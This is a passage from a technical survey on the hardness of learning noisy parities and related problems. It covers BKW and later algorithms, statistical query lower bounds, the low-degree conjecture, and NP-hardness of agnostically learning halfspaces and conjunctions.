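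With so many examples, there are much shorter sums than the ones BKW finds. Blum and colleagues note that a method for finding sums within a constant factor of the shortest would reduce the time to 2^O(√n). They also extend the algorithm to inputs from any distribution. This version stores one example for each block value it meets and uses it to cancel that block in later examples. It makes no prediction when it meets a new value, which can happen only a limited number of times.

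### Making do with fewer examples

BKW uses about as many examples as it takes steps, although a number proportional to n is enough to determine the answer. In 2005 Vadim Lyubashevsky reduced the requirement to n^(1+c) examples for any small constant c. In *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) explain how his algorithm works. It makes new examples by adding up random sets of q original ones, then runs BKW on these sums. There must be at least 2^(2n) possible sets for the sums to behave like fresh random examples, so q must be of order n/log n.

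The manufactured labels are very noisy, with a bias of only (1 − 2η)^q, so BKW has to combine far fewer of them. With ½ log log n blocks, it combines about √(log n). The exponent of the bias is then of order n/√(log n), so BKW needs 2^O(n/√(log n)) votes. Each block now has about 2n/log log n bits, so the tables dominate the running time, which is 2^O(n/log log n). This makes γ of order 1/log log n, which tends to 0 even more slowly than before, since log₂log₂n reaches 5 only when n is about four billion.

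### Parities on a few bits

Suppose the secret parity uses only k of the n bits, with k much smaller than n. There are about n^k such parities, ignoring factors that depend on k alone, and a number of examples proportional to k log n is enough to identify the right one. BKW helps little here because its running time depends on n rather than k. In the best known algorithms, γ is a constant.

Valiant's *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas* turns the task into a search for a correlated pair. The method computes the parity of every set of k/2 bits on each example, which gives a list of about N = n^(k/2) columns. It then makes a second list by adding the example's label to each entry, modulo 2. If the secret set is split into two halves of size k/2, the first list's column for one half and the second list's column for the other agree on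 a fraction 1 − η of the examples, while unrelated columns agree on about half. Comparing every pair takes N² = n^k comparisons, which is no better than enumeration.

Valiant instead puts the columns into random groups, sums the columns in each group, and compares all the groups at once by fast matrix multiplication. Given enough examples, the agreement between the two halves stands out from chance agreements, so the algorithm needs to search only the groups containing those halves. This finds the pair in time N^1.62, which is n^(0.81k), and a related method improves the bound to just under n^(0.80k). The noise rate affects only a polynomial factor, so γ is about 0.80 for every fixed η below 1/2.

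An earlier algorithm by Grigorescu and colleagues is faster than Valiant's when the noise rate η is below about 0.38. Its exponent is (1 + 4η²)k/2, so γ is 0.52 at η = 0.1 and approaches 1/2 as η approaches 0. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, enumeration takes on the order of 10^30 steps, Valiant's algorithm 10^24, and the earlier algorithm, at η = 0.1, about 4 × 10^15.

*Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) still lists Valiant's algorithm as the best for general noise. It also states the standard conjecture that no algorithm runs in time n^o(k). If the conjecture holds, γ cannot tend to 0 for sparse parities, although it does for parities on all n bits.

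### When each equation is short

In the noisy k-XOR problem, the secret may involve any of the n bits, but each input has only k ones, so each example is an equation in k unknowns. Researchers usually study the testing version, in which the learner decides whether the labels come from a noisy parity or are coin flips. With 2n examples, the learner has enough information to decide, because ERM can check whether some parity fits unusually well, but this requires searching 2^n parities.

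Faster methods look for a cycle, a set of examples whose inputs add up to zero. The secret then cancels out of the sum of the labels, leaving only the errors. If a cycle has L examples and η is well below 1/L, the labels almost always add up to zero, whereas labels chosen by coin flips do so half the time.

*A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) compares four ways of finding cycles. The figures here assume k = 5, n = 10,000 and η = 0.001, and ignore constant factors. Plain elimination finds a cycle among any 10,001 examples, but the cycle may contain thousands of them and several wrong labels, which hide the signal. With 10^10 examples, two are likely to have exactly the same input, and these form a cycle by themselves. With 10^8, the learner can choose 1,000 of the variables and run elimination on only the examples that lie entirely within them. The resulting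 cycles have at most about 1,000 examples, short enough for some signal to survive.

Bangachev's improvement needs about 10^7 examples. It keeps those with exactly two variables outside the chosen 1,000 and treats each example as a line joining those two variables in a network. Adding the equations around a closed loop cancels the outside variables, because each appears twice, and leaves an equation in the chosen 1,000. The learner finds many loops and then runs elimination on the resulting equations. The method extends one that Alon and Feige published in 2009 for k = 3, a connection Bangachev found with the help of AI.

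All four methods run in time n^O(k) in the ranges where they work. Compared with the number of parities, 2^n, this means γ tends to 0 for small k. The data suffice at 20,000 examples, but no algorithm this fast is known for sample sizes between that and 10^7. Short enough cycles exist from roughly 300,000 examples, but nobody knows how to find them quickly.

Researchers have tried to characterise the hard instances by their structure. A system of equations is expanding if every small set of equations involves many different variables, which rules out short cycles. Several researchers conjectured that expansion alone makes noisy k-XOR hard. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) disproved this by constructing expanding systems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the number of equations, even at η = 1/3. The noisy labels in these systems are corrupted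 words of a Reed–Muller code, whose codewords list the values of a low-degree polynomial at every point, and known decoding methods remove the errors. In this construction, γ also tends to 0.

These instances are specially built, with k growing as a power of log n, and they do not make random k-XOR easier. They do weaken the evidence for hardness from lower bounds against low-degree polynomials, a standard test of whether a statistical problem is hard. Those bounds suggest that these instances need exponential time. Bangachev raises a similar objection for random instances, where the same test predicts hardness in ranges that the elimination-based methods solve.

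### How other learning problems reduce to noisy parity

*New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* (Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2006) showed that a fast algorithm for noisy parity would solve several other problems when the inputs are uniformly random.

In agnostic learning of parities, the labels may look nothing like a single parity with random noise, but only a few parities can fit them well. A parity's correlation with the labels is 1 minus twice its error, so random guessing has correlation 0. Under uniform inputs, the squared correlations of all 2^n parities add up to at most 1. At most 25 parities can therefore have a correlation of 0.2 or more, which corresponds to an error of 0.4 or less.

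The reduction isolates one of those few. It adds to each input x a random string z from a chosen family. A parity's correlation survives if its labels on x and x + z are related in a known way for every z in the family. For other parities the relation varies at random with z, so their correlations average out to zero. A further transformation weakens the small correlations that remain. With a suitable family, the new examples are statistically close to examples of a single parity with random noise, at a somewhat higher noise rate, so an LPN algorithm can find that parity. Combined with BKW, the reduction gave the first non-trivial algorithm for agnostic parity learning under uniform inputs, which runs in time 2^O(n/log n).

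*On Agnostic Boosting and Parity Learning* (2008) obtained the same running time for every input distribution by combining many weak predictors into an accurate one. A polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely, because finding a nearly best parity under arbitrary distributions is NP-hard. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) cites this hardness as a reason for restricting its new parity learner to clean labels.

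Learning juntas, which are functions of only k of the n inputs, also reduces to learning noisy parities. For example, the rule "x₁ and x₂" agrees with the parity x₁ on three of the four input combinations, so it looks like x₁ with a noise rate of 1/4, even though the inputs determine exactly where the disagreements fall. Every non-constant junta is correlated with some parity of its relevant bits, although the correlation may be as small as about 2^−k. The reduction uses a noisy-parity algorithm to find such a parity, which reveals some of the relevant bits.

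Valiant's algorithm therefore also finds the relevant bits of a noisy junta in time n^(0.80k), compared with about n^k for trying every set of k bits. For juntas with clean labels, Valiant achieves n^(0.60k). Measured against the number of sets, γ is 0.80 for noisy labels and 0.60 for clean ones.

A similar argument covers DNF formulas with any number of conjunctions. Under uniform inputs, a conjunction of t conditions holds for one input in 2^t. In a formula with r conjunctions, those with more than about log₂(r/ε) conditions almost never affect the output, so the reduction needs only parities on about that many bits. This lowers the exponent of n in the running time from log₂(r/ε) to about 0.80·log₂(r/ε). With eight conjunctions and ε = 1/8, the running time falls from about n^6 to about n^4.8.

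These reductions show that noisy parity is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas, not that DNF formulas are hard to learn. A better algorithm for noisy parity would give a better one for DNF, but a better DNF algorithm might not help with parity. For noisy juntas, the reduction also holds in the other direction, because a noisy parity on k bits is itself a noisy junta. To prove that another problem is hard, researchers reduce noisy parity to it. *Embedding Hard Learning Problems into Gaussian Space* (Klivans and Kothari, 2014) does this for agnostic learning of halfspaces.

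### The record in late 2026

In September 2026, Kothari and colleagues described BKW and Lyubashevsky's version as the state of the art after more than 20 years. Their paper gives algorithms that match both running times for a related task, refutation. Given random labels, a refutation algorithm must produce a proof that no parity fits more than a fraction 1/2 + ε of them. Such a proof in effect shows that ERM would find nothing useful.

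BKW does not provide such a proof, because the sums it selects might miss a parity that fits the original examples. The new algorithm therefore adds all pairs of examples within groups of equal size. If some parity fits a fraction 1/2 + β of the examples, it fits at least 1/2 + β² of the sums, up to small corrections. Once every block is zero, all parities predict 0, so the fraction of labels that are 0 gives an upper bound on β.

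The paper also shows that proving BKW optimal would be hard. For sparse equations, the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a family of optimisation methods, captures the best known refutation algorithms, so lower bounds against it count as evidence of hardness. For denser equations, Kothari and colleagues prove a lower bound that researchers usually read as 2^Ω(n) time, but their own algorithm runs faster than that.

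LPN also has little support from worst-case assumptions. *Worst-Case Hardness for LPN and Cryptographic Hashing via Code Smoothing*, by Brakerski, Lyubashevsky and colleagues, gave the first reduction to LPN from a worst-case problem, but that problem has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm, and the reduction applies only when η is extremely close to 1/2. The main evidence that LPN is hard is that two decades of effort have failed to improve the exponent.

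In October 2026, new algorithms for satisfiability refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but a faster satisfiability algorithm does not automatically speed up LPN. The obvious way to translate LPN into satisfiability needs on the order of n² variables, because each of about n equations involves about n/2 secret bits and every partial sum needs its own variable. An algorithm that runs in time subexponential in n² can still be slower than trying all 2^n secrets.

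## Lower bounds for algorithms that use only averages

BKW picks out individual examples whose inputs agree on a block of bits. Most learning algorithms instead compute averages over the data, such as the error rate of a rule or the slope of a loss, and use them to adjust their hypothesis. Researchers can prove that such algorithms need exponential time to learn parities, without any assumption about P and NP.

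### The statistical query model

*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) defines a model in which the learner never sees an example. The learner submits a statistical query (SQ), which consists of a function q that maps each labelled example to a number between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. An oracle may reply with any number within τ of the average of q over the true distribution, even one chosen to mislead the learner.

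The tolerance τ stands in for the number of examples. An average over m examples is typically off by about 1/√m, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to roughly 10,000 examples. An efficient SQ learner makes polynomially many queries, each quick to evaluate, and keeps 1/τ at most polynomial.

The elimination algorithm for conjunctions fits this model after a small change. The original algorithm strikes out a condition as soon as one spam email fails it. The modified algorithm estimates, for each condition, the probability that an email is spam and fails the condition, and keeps the conditions for which the estimate is close to 0.

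### Why averages survive random noise

Kearns proved that any class efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable under random classification noise, at every rate η below 1/2. The learner only has to recover each noiseless average from noisy data. For some inputs, the query's value does not depend on the label, so noise has no effect. For the rest, a flipped label swaps the query's two possible values, which distorts the average by a known amount.

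Suppose η = 1/4 and the eight possible emails are equally common. No spam lacks a link, so the true probability of "spam with no link" is 0. But half of all emails have no link, and noise marks a quarter of those as spam, so the noisy data give 1/8. The learner subtracts η times the fraction of emails for which the label matters, then divides by 1 − 2η:

(1/8 − 1/4 · 1/2) / (1/2) = 0

The true probability of "spam with no attachment" is 1/8. The noisy data give 3/16, and the same correction returns 1/8. The learner therefore keeps "has a link" and drops "has an attachment".

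Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies sampling errors, so the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, or 25 times as many at η = 0.4. If η is unknown, the learner can try a range of guesses and keep the hypothesis that best fits the noisy data. The correction does not work for Massart or adversarial noise.

### Which algorithms fit the model

*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) lists methods that researchers have adapted to statistical queries, including gradient descent, support vector machines, convex optimisation, principal component analysis, k-means clustering and simulated annealing. The few exceptions it names are variants of Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing. BKW is a bucketing method, so it is one of the exceptions.

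Gradient descent on the whole distribution uses only averages, because the slope of the loss is the average of the slopes for single examples. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and whether gradient descent can then learn more than an SQ algorithm depends on the batch size b and the rounding precision ρ of the computed slopes. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves that when b is well above log(n)/ρ², gradient descent can learn only what an SQ algorithm can. When b is below 1/(8ρ), it can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination.

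If the computer rounds slopes to multiples of 1/1,024, the first case covers batches of many millions of examples, and the second covers batches of fewer than 128. The imitation requires a network built so that its slopes reveal individual examples bit by bit, so it does not show that ordinary training on an ordinary network would find a parity.

### The bound for parities

For uniformly random inputs, an SQ learner with tolerance τ needs about 2^n·τ² queries to learn parities on n bits. The proof is simpler with labels of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, because the correlation of two functions is then the average of their product. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is 0.

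Any query can be split into a part that ignores the label y and a part that multiplies it:

q(x, y) = a(x) + y·h(x)

Here a(x) is the average of q(x, 1) and q(x, −1), and h(x) is half their difference. The average of a(x) does not depend on the secret parity, so the learner can gain information about that parity only from its correlation with h.

The squared correlations of h with all 2^n parities sum to at most 1, because the parities are mutually uncorrelated and h takes values between −1 and 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation with h above τ in absolute value. If the oracle always replies with the average of a(x), its reply is valid for every other parity, so the query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates.

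With n = 50 and τ = 2^−10, there are 2^50 parities and each query rules out at most 2^20 of them. The learner therefore needs about 2^30 queries, roughly a billion. After half that number, at least 2^49 parities are still consistent with every reply. The proof does not limit how long the learner takes to evaluate a query or choose the next one.

A smaller tolerance τ lets each query rule out more parities, but estimating the reply from data then takes more examples, about 1/τ² per query. The number of queries times the number of examples per query is at least about 2^n for every τ. An SQ learner therefore has γ = 1 when we count evaluations, the same as enumeration.

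Learning parities from averages is hard even when the oracle's errors are not chosen to mislead the learner. Kearns shows in his proof that when the secret is a random parity, the reply to a fixed yes-or-no query has a standard deviation of at most 2^−(n/2+1), which is about 1.5 × 10^−8 for n = 50. Reyzin also cites a theorem, first proved by Ke Yang, for oracles that report actual averages over fresh examples. It implies that a learner needs on the order of 2^n examples in total to learn parities.

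All the labels in this argument are correct, so Gaussian elimination can solve the same 50-bit problem with little more than 50 examples and about 125,000 steps.

### Statistical query dimension

The argument also works for rules that are only nearly uncorrelated. The SQ dimension of a class, for a given input distribution, is the largest number D such that the class contains D rules whose pairwise correlations are at most 1/D in absolute value. For parities, D = 2^n. Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst and others proved in 1994 that a learner with tolerance τ needs at least (Dτ² − 1)/2 queries.

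If the dimension is small, a learner can easily do slightly better than guessing. It takes a largest possible set of D nearly uncorrelated rules and queries the correlation of each with the target. At least one rule must be noticeably correlated with the target, since otherwise the target could be added to make a larger set.

Richer classes often have a high SQ dimension because they contain parities. A DNF formula can express the parity of three bits with one conjunction for each of the four inputs that have an odd number of ones. The parity of ten bits takes 512 conjunctions. With 1,000 features, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose the ten bits, so the class of DNF formulas with 512 conjunctions has an SQ dimension at least that large. Decision trees also contain parities. Reyzin suggests this helps explain why nobody has found efficient algorithms for either class, even with clean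 labels.

The SQ dimension can be far larger than the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which determines how many examples are enough. Parities on n bits, for example, have SQ dimension 2^n and Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension n. Alexander Sherstov proved that the gap is never much wider than this, since a class of Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension v has SQ dimension at most 2^O(v).

But a low SQ dimension does not guarantee accurate learning. One example is the class of rules "x₁ or P", where P is any parity of the other bits. Always answering 1 is right on three quarters of the inputs, but doing much better requires finding P. Vitaly Feldman adapted the definition to cover high accuracy and agnostic learning. The agnostic version implies that no efficient SQ algorithm can learn conjunctions from adversarial labels.

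### Hiding a direction in Gaussian data

When the inputs are real numbers, SQ hardness usually comes from a secret direction v, and the problem of finding v is called non-Gaussian component analysis. The data have d coordinates. They follow some distribution A along v and a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) in every direction perpendicular to v.

Suppose A gives +1 and −1 with equal probability, so that the data lie on two parallel sheets. The mean, variance and third moment along v are 0, 1 and 0, as for a standard Gaussian. The fourth moment, the average of the fourth power, is the first to differ, at 1 instead of 3. With more sheets, A can match more moments. If the sheets have some thickness, the data form "parallel pancakes", the term used in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021).

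If A matches the first k moments of a Gaussian, every polynomial of degree k or less has the same average as on purely Gaussian data. A learner can find v by estimating moments of order k + 1, which takes about d^(k+1) examples. With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to d is usually enough.

*Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012) had extended statistical queries (SQ) to problems like this one, which have no labels. In 2017 Diakonikolas, Kane and Alistair Stewart proved that even to tell whether a secret direction exists, an SQ algorithm needs either a tolerance as small as d^−Ω(k) or a number of queries exponential in a power of d.

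The secret directions play the role of the parities. Two random directions in d dimensions are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of about 1/√d. The correlation between the corresponding data distributions, measured relative to a Gaussian, is at most about (1/√d)^(k+1). For d = 10,000 and k = 3, this bound is 0.01^4, or 10^−8. Exponentially many directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each query rules out only a tiny fraction of them.

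The 2017 theorem did not cover distributions such as the one with two exact sheets, because it required A to be spread out enough for a certain distance from the Gaussian to be finite. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) removes that condition, so matching moments is enough. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) proves that a range of algorithms in the sum-of-squares hierarchy fail with fewer than about d^((k+1)/2) examples.

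### From hidden directions to noisy halfspaces

*The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) uses the construction to show that halfspaces are hard to learn agnostically. The inputs are Gaussian in every direction, and only the labels depend on the secret direction v. Each label depends on the input's coordinate along v through a function f that is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree up to k. The positive and negative examples therefore each match the first k moments of a Gaussian along v, which makes the labels hard for an SQ learner to distinguish from coin flips.

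The labels must still favour some halfspace. Suppose f has correlation 2ε with the halfspace whose boundary is perpendicular to v. This halfspace has error 1/2 − ε, so a learner that comes within ε/2 of OPT must output a rule with error at most 1/2 − ε/2. If the labels were coin flips, no rule could have error below 1/2. Measuring the error of the learner's rule would therefore show which kind of labels it had received.

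The strength of the bound depends on how large k can be. By linear programming duality, f's greatest possible correlation with the halfspace equals the average error of the best degree-k polynomial approximation to it. A halfspace jumps from −1 to +1 at its boundary, and approximating that jump with average error ε takes a polynomial of degree about 1/ε². So a suitable f exists for k up to order 1/ε², which gives an SQ bound of d^Ω(1/ε²).

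Halving ε multiplies the exponent by four. For a fixed ε, the bound is polynomial in d, so it is compatible with a γ that tends to 0, but it rules out any SQ algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. A known algorithm matches the bound (see the section on halfspaces). *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2026) extends the argument to a version of the problem with a more lenient benchmark.

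The exponent grows for richer classes. For rules based on the sign of a degree-r polynomial instead of a linear function, the bound is d^Ω(r²/ε²).

Hidden directions also give a lower bound for Massart noise when the inputs may follow any distribution. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* proves that no efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant times η, even if OPT is close to 0. The efficient algorithm from 2019, which guarantees error η + ε, is therefore within a constant factor of the best error an efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee.

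### The link to low-degree polynomials

The low-degree test from the last section, a standard check for hardness, is closely related to statistical queries. It evaluates a polynomial of limited degree in the coordinates of all the examples together. It succeeds if the polynomial's average on structured data differs from its average on pure noise by more than its standard deviation on noise. Although the polynomial can combine several examples and a statistical query uses only one at a time, *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* (Brennan, Bresler and colleagues, 2020) proves that the two methods have nearly the same power on problems that satisfy a mild condition, which adding a little noise usually ensures. If an SQ algorithm succeeds with fewer than about 2^(k/2) queries, a polynomial of degree k² also succeeds. If a polynomial of degree k succeeds, the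 standard SQ argument cannot prove a bound above 2^O(k) queries. Lower bounds against the two methods are therefore not independent evidence that a problem is hard.

### Algorithms that escape the bounds

SQ bounds are theorems about one family of algorithms, so refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect them. They do not necessarily apply to other algorithms. For example, learning parities from noiseless data is exponentially hard for SQ algorithms, but Gaussian elimination does it in polynomial time.

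Gaussian elimination fails when the data are noisy, but some other algorithms outside the SQ family still work. Kearns asked whether every class that is efficiently learnable with random noise is also efficiently learnable from statistical queries. The parities on the first log n · log log n bits are a counterexample. BKW learns them in polynomial time with random noise, but no efficient SQ algorithm can, because their SQ dimension is about n^(log log n), which grows faster than any polynomial.

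Another exception comes from lattice reduction, which looks for short vectors among the whole-number combinations of given vectors. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) applies it to the hidden-direction problem with two exact sheets. The resulting algorithm needs d + 1 examples, whereas the best earlier polynomial-time method needed about d², which bounds for low-degree polynomials had suggested was unavoidable.

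A case with d = 2 shows how it works. Suppose the three examples are (0.04, 1.22), (0.36, −1.52) and (0.28, 1.04). Any three vectors in the plane satisfy a linear relation, and here it is

0.8·x₁ + 0.3·x₂ − 0.5·x₃ = 0

The same relation must hold for the coordinates along v, each of which is +1 or −1. The only signs that satisfy it are (+1, −1, +1) and (−1, +1, −1), because 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. Solving v·x₁ = 1 and v·x₂ = −1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). With 50 dimensions there are 2^51 sign patterns, but the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm for lattice reduction finds the right one in polynomial time.

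Zadik and colleagues noted that they had not beaten any SQ bound known at the time, since those bounds applied only to sheets with some thickness. The 2024 theorem on matching moments covers sheets with no thickness, and so establishes that lattice reduction outperforms every efficient SQ algorithm on such data.

LLL can return a vector longer than the shortest one by a factor exponential in d, so the method finds the right signs only if the errors in the relation are exponentially small. Diakonikolas and Kane's version, which uses 2d examples, tolerates errors of about 2^−Ω(d). Both versions fail if the thickness of the sheets is one over a polynomial in d.

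Such failures encouraged the view that noise removes the exceptions. Samuel Hopkins made this view precise in 2018 with the low-degree conjecture, which states roughly that if low-degree polynomials cannot detect a hidden structure in a sufficiently symmetric problem, then no efficient algorithm can detect it once a little noise is added. The 2025 survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* calls the noise condition essential because elimination and LLL would otherwise be counterexamples. The easy k-XOR systems that Błasiok and colleagues constructed contain noise but lack the required symmetry.

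The conjecture is false even with both conditions. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version about algorithms that run in slightly more than polynomial time. Mao's *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (July 2026) refuted the standard version. It gives a family of symmetric problems that efficient algorithms solve despite the noise, although low-degree polynomials detect nothing. Mao concludes that a correct conjecture would need a further condition.

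An SQ or low-degree bound for a noisy problem therefore rules out most commonly used methods, but it cannot rule out an algorithm that exploits special algebraic structure. There is also separate evidence that hidden directions are hard to find. If the sheets are thin but not exponentially thin, finding the direction is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers rely on (see the section on cryptography).

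## NP-hardness of finding the best hypothesis in a class

Lower bounds for statistical queries do not apply to algorithms such as lattice reduction, which work differently. Assuming P ≠ NP, NP-hardness results apply to every polynomial-time algorithm, but they cover only learners that must output a rule of a prescribed form, and they concern worst-case data.

### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

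The examples that encoded three-colouring in the first section also show that ERM is NP-hard for conjunctions. In a graph with n vertices, each vertex gives a positive example whose only 0 is in that vertex's position, and each edge gives a negative example whose only 0s are in the positions of its two endpoints.

A conjunction that requires a 1 in each of some chosen places wrongly rejects the positive example of every chosen point and wrongly accepts the negative example of every edge with no chosen end. Choosing one end of such an edge removes that error and adds only one, so the best conjunction makes exactly as many errors as there are points in the smallest set that touches every edge. (A negated condition does not help, because it rejects at least n − 1 of the positive examples, and any n − 1 points touch every edge.) Finding the size of that set is the vertex cover problem, which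 is NP-hard.

For a triangle, the positive examples are 011, 101 and 110, and the negative examples are 001, 010 and 100. Two vertices are needed to touch all three edges, and the best conjunctions, such as "the first and second bits are both 1", make two errors.

This proof applies only if the learner must make the fewest possible errors. On a network with 1,000 points and 10,000 edges, a learner with ε = 0.01 may make 110 more errors than the best conjunction, so it need not find the smallest set. Researchers therefore looked for a gap between the best rule and anything an efficient learner could find. They measured it by agreement, the share of examples that a rule labels correctly. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) lists the early results. For halfspaces, the fraction of the best possible agreement shown to be NP-hard to reach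 fell from 261/262 to 415/418 and then to 84/85. For conjunctions, it fell from 767/770 to 58/59. None of these results ruled out an efficient learner that always reached 98% of the best agreement.

### No better than guessing

Two papers in 2006 closed the gap by proving that, for every constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels a fraction 1/2 + ε of the examples correctly, even when some halfspace labels a fraction 1 − ε correctly. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved this for examples with binary coordinates. Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues proved it for real-valued coordinates, in the same paper as their reductions to noisy parity.

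With ε = 0.01, the theorem shows that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels 51% of the examples correctly, even when some halfspace labels 99% correctly. The result could not be much stronger. Always predicting the more common label gets at least 50% right, and when some halfspace fits all the examples, linear programming finds one in polynomial time, so a badly placed 1% of wrong labels is enough to make an easy problem NP-hard.

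### How the proof works

The proof starts from the Label Cover problem. An instance is a network in which every point must receive a label from a fixed alphabet. Every edge joins a left point to a right point and has a table of allowed label pairs, in which each right label goes with exactly one left label. For any δ > 0, if the alphabet is large enough, it is NP-hard to tell whether some assignment of labels satisfies every edge or no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ of them.

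The argument is simplest when the tables are one-to-one, meaning each symbol on the left also goes with only one on the right. Label Cover with such tables is called Unique Games. Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues (2010), in *Hardness Results for Agnostically Learning Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions*, use it to give a short proof of the 2006 theorem.

The first step gives each point of the network a block of coordinates, one per symbol. With 1,000 points and 50 symbols, an example has 50,000 coordinates. An assignment of symbols becomes a halfspace with weight +1 on the assigned symbol's coordinate in each left block, −1 on the assigned symbol's coordinate in each right block, and 0 elsewhere.

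The second step generates the examples. Each one belongs to a randomly chosen edge and is zero outside the blocks of its two ends. Suppose the edge's table pairs each symbol with itself. The reduction then

- fills the right block with 50 independent Gaussian numbers and copies them into the left block,
- disturbs each copied number with probability 0.1, by adding another Gaussian number to it, and
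- picks the example's label at random and adds a tiny amount, 2^−50, to the whole left block if the label is positive, or subtracts it if the label is negative.

A halfspace that selects the same symbol in both blocks computes the difference between two matching numbers. Unless the entry for that symbol was disturbed, the difference is exactly ±2^−50, and its sign is the label. The halfspace is therefore correct on the 90% of examples where the entry is undisturbed and on half of the remaining 10%, for a total of 95%.

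A halfspace that averages all 50 differences does far worse, with an accuracy of 50.3%. The tiny signal determines its output only if none of the 50 entries was disturbed, which has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Otherwise the disturbance is vastly larger than 2^−50, and the output is no better than chance. A halfspace that uses different symbols in the two blocks subtracts unrelated Gaussian numbers, so it is right half the time.

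The last step is to turn an accurate halfspace into an assignment. To do noticeably better than guessing on an edge, the halfspace must put almost all its weight in the edge's two blocks on a few matching symbols. The heavy coordinates in each block give a short list of candidate symbols for that point. If the lists have at most ten symbols, picking one at random from each satisfies such an edge with probability at least 1/100. A halfspace with overall accuracy 1/2 + ε has accuracy above 1/2 + ε/2 on at least a fraction ε of the edges, so the random picks satisfy at least ε/100 of all edges on average.

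If no assignment satisfies that many edges, no such halfspace exists. If some assignment satisfies nearly all edges, a halfspace with accuracy close to 95% exists, and lowering the chance of disturbance brings that accuracy closer to 100%. A learner that could find a halfspace with accuracy 1/2 + ε whenever one with accuracy 1 − ε exists would therefore distinguish the two kinds of network.

### When even a conjunction fits

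Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues strengthened the theorem by showing that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is right on a fraction 1/2 + ε of the examples, even when some conjunction is right on a fraction 1 − ε. Every conjunction is a halfspace. For example, "link and stranger" is true exactly when the two features' 0/1 digits add up to at least 2. The theorem therefore covers proper learning of conjunctions, of halfspaces, and of decision lists (ordered lists of if-then rules, each about one feature), which include all conjunctions and are themselves halfspaces.

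Their test uses binary examples and constraints that join k points at a time. An example is a table of bits with a row for each of the k points and a column for each symbol. The honest rule is the "or" of one column. (Exchanging 0s with 1s, in the inputs and the labels, turns it into a conjunction.)

In a simplified version with k = 10,000, every column of a positive example has a single 1 in a random row. A column of a negative example is all zeros 99% of the time and has 100 ones otherwise. The "or" of a column is right on every positive example and on 99% of the negative ones. But each bit is 1 with probability 1/10,000 in both cases, so any weighted sum of the bits has the same average on positive and negative examples.

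The full construction mixes in further kinds of column until the averages of all products of up to four bits are also the same for both labels. A version of the central limit theorem then implies that a weighted sum spread over many columns has nearly the same distribution for both labels, so it is useless for telling the labels apart. If each row relies on a few columns of its own, fixing those bits settles at most one bit per column, and the averages of products of up to three of the column's other bits still match. A halfspace can therefore beat guessing only if at least two rows rely on the same column, which means those rows rely on compatible symbols.

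A weight can affect a halfspace's output even when it is tiny compared with the others. In 10^100·x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, for example, the second weight decides the outcome whenever x₁ = 0. But Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues show that if successive weights shrink steadily in this way, the learner can set all but the largest to zero with almost no change in accuracy. This works because their construction replaces a small share of the bits with random ones, which nearly always outweigh the discarded terms.

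This argument again starts from one-to-one tables. In general Label Cover, several symbols of one point may go with the same symbol of another, and their coordinates then have to be near-copies of each other. The pattern of copies reveals which edge produced the example, so the test fails. The paper avoids this by using instances in which any two symbols of a point go with the same symbol of the neighbouring point on only a tiny fraction of its edges. The few large weights of a halfspace then almost never fall on copies. Label Cover is NP-hard even with this restriction, so the theorem needs no assumption beyond P ≠ NP.

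Subhash Khot and Rishi Saket proved a similar result for a different kind of output hypothesis. Even when some conjunction fits a fraction 1 − ε of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a conjunction of clauses that fits a fraction 1/2 + ε, where each clause is an "or" of up to t conditions and t is any constant.

### Polynomial thresholds and the Unique Games Conjecture

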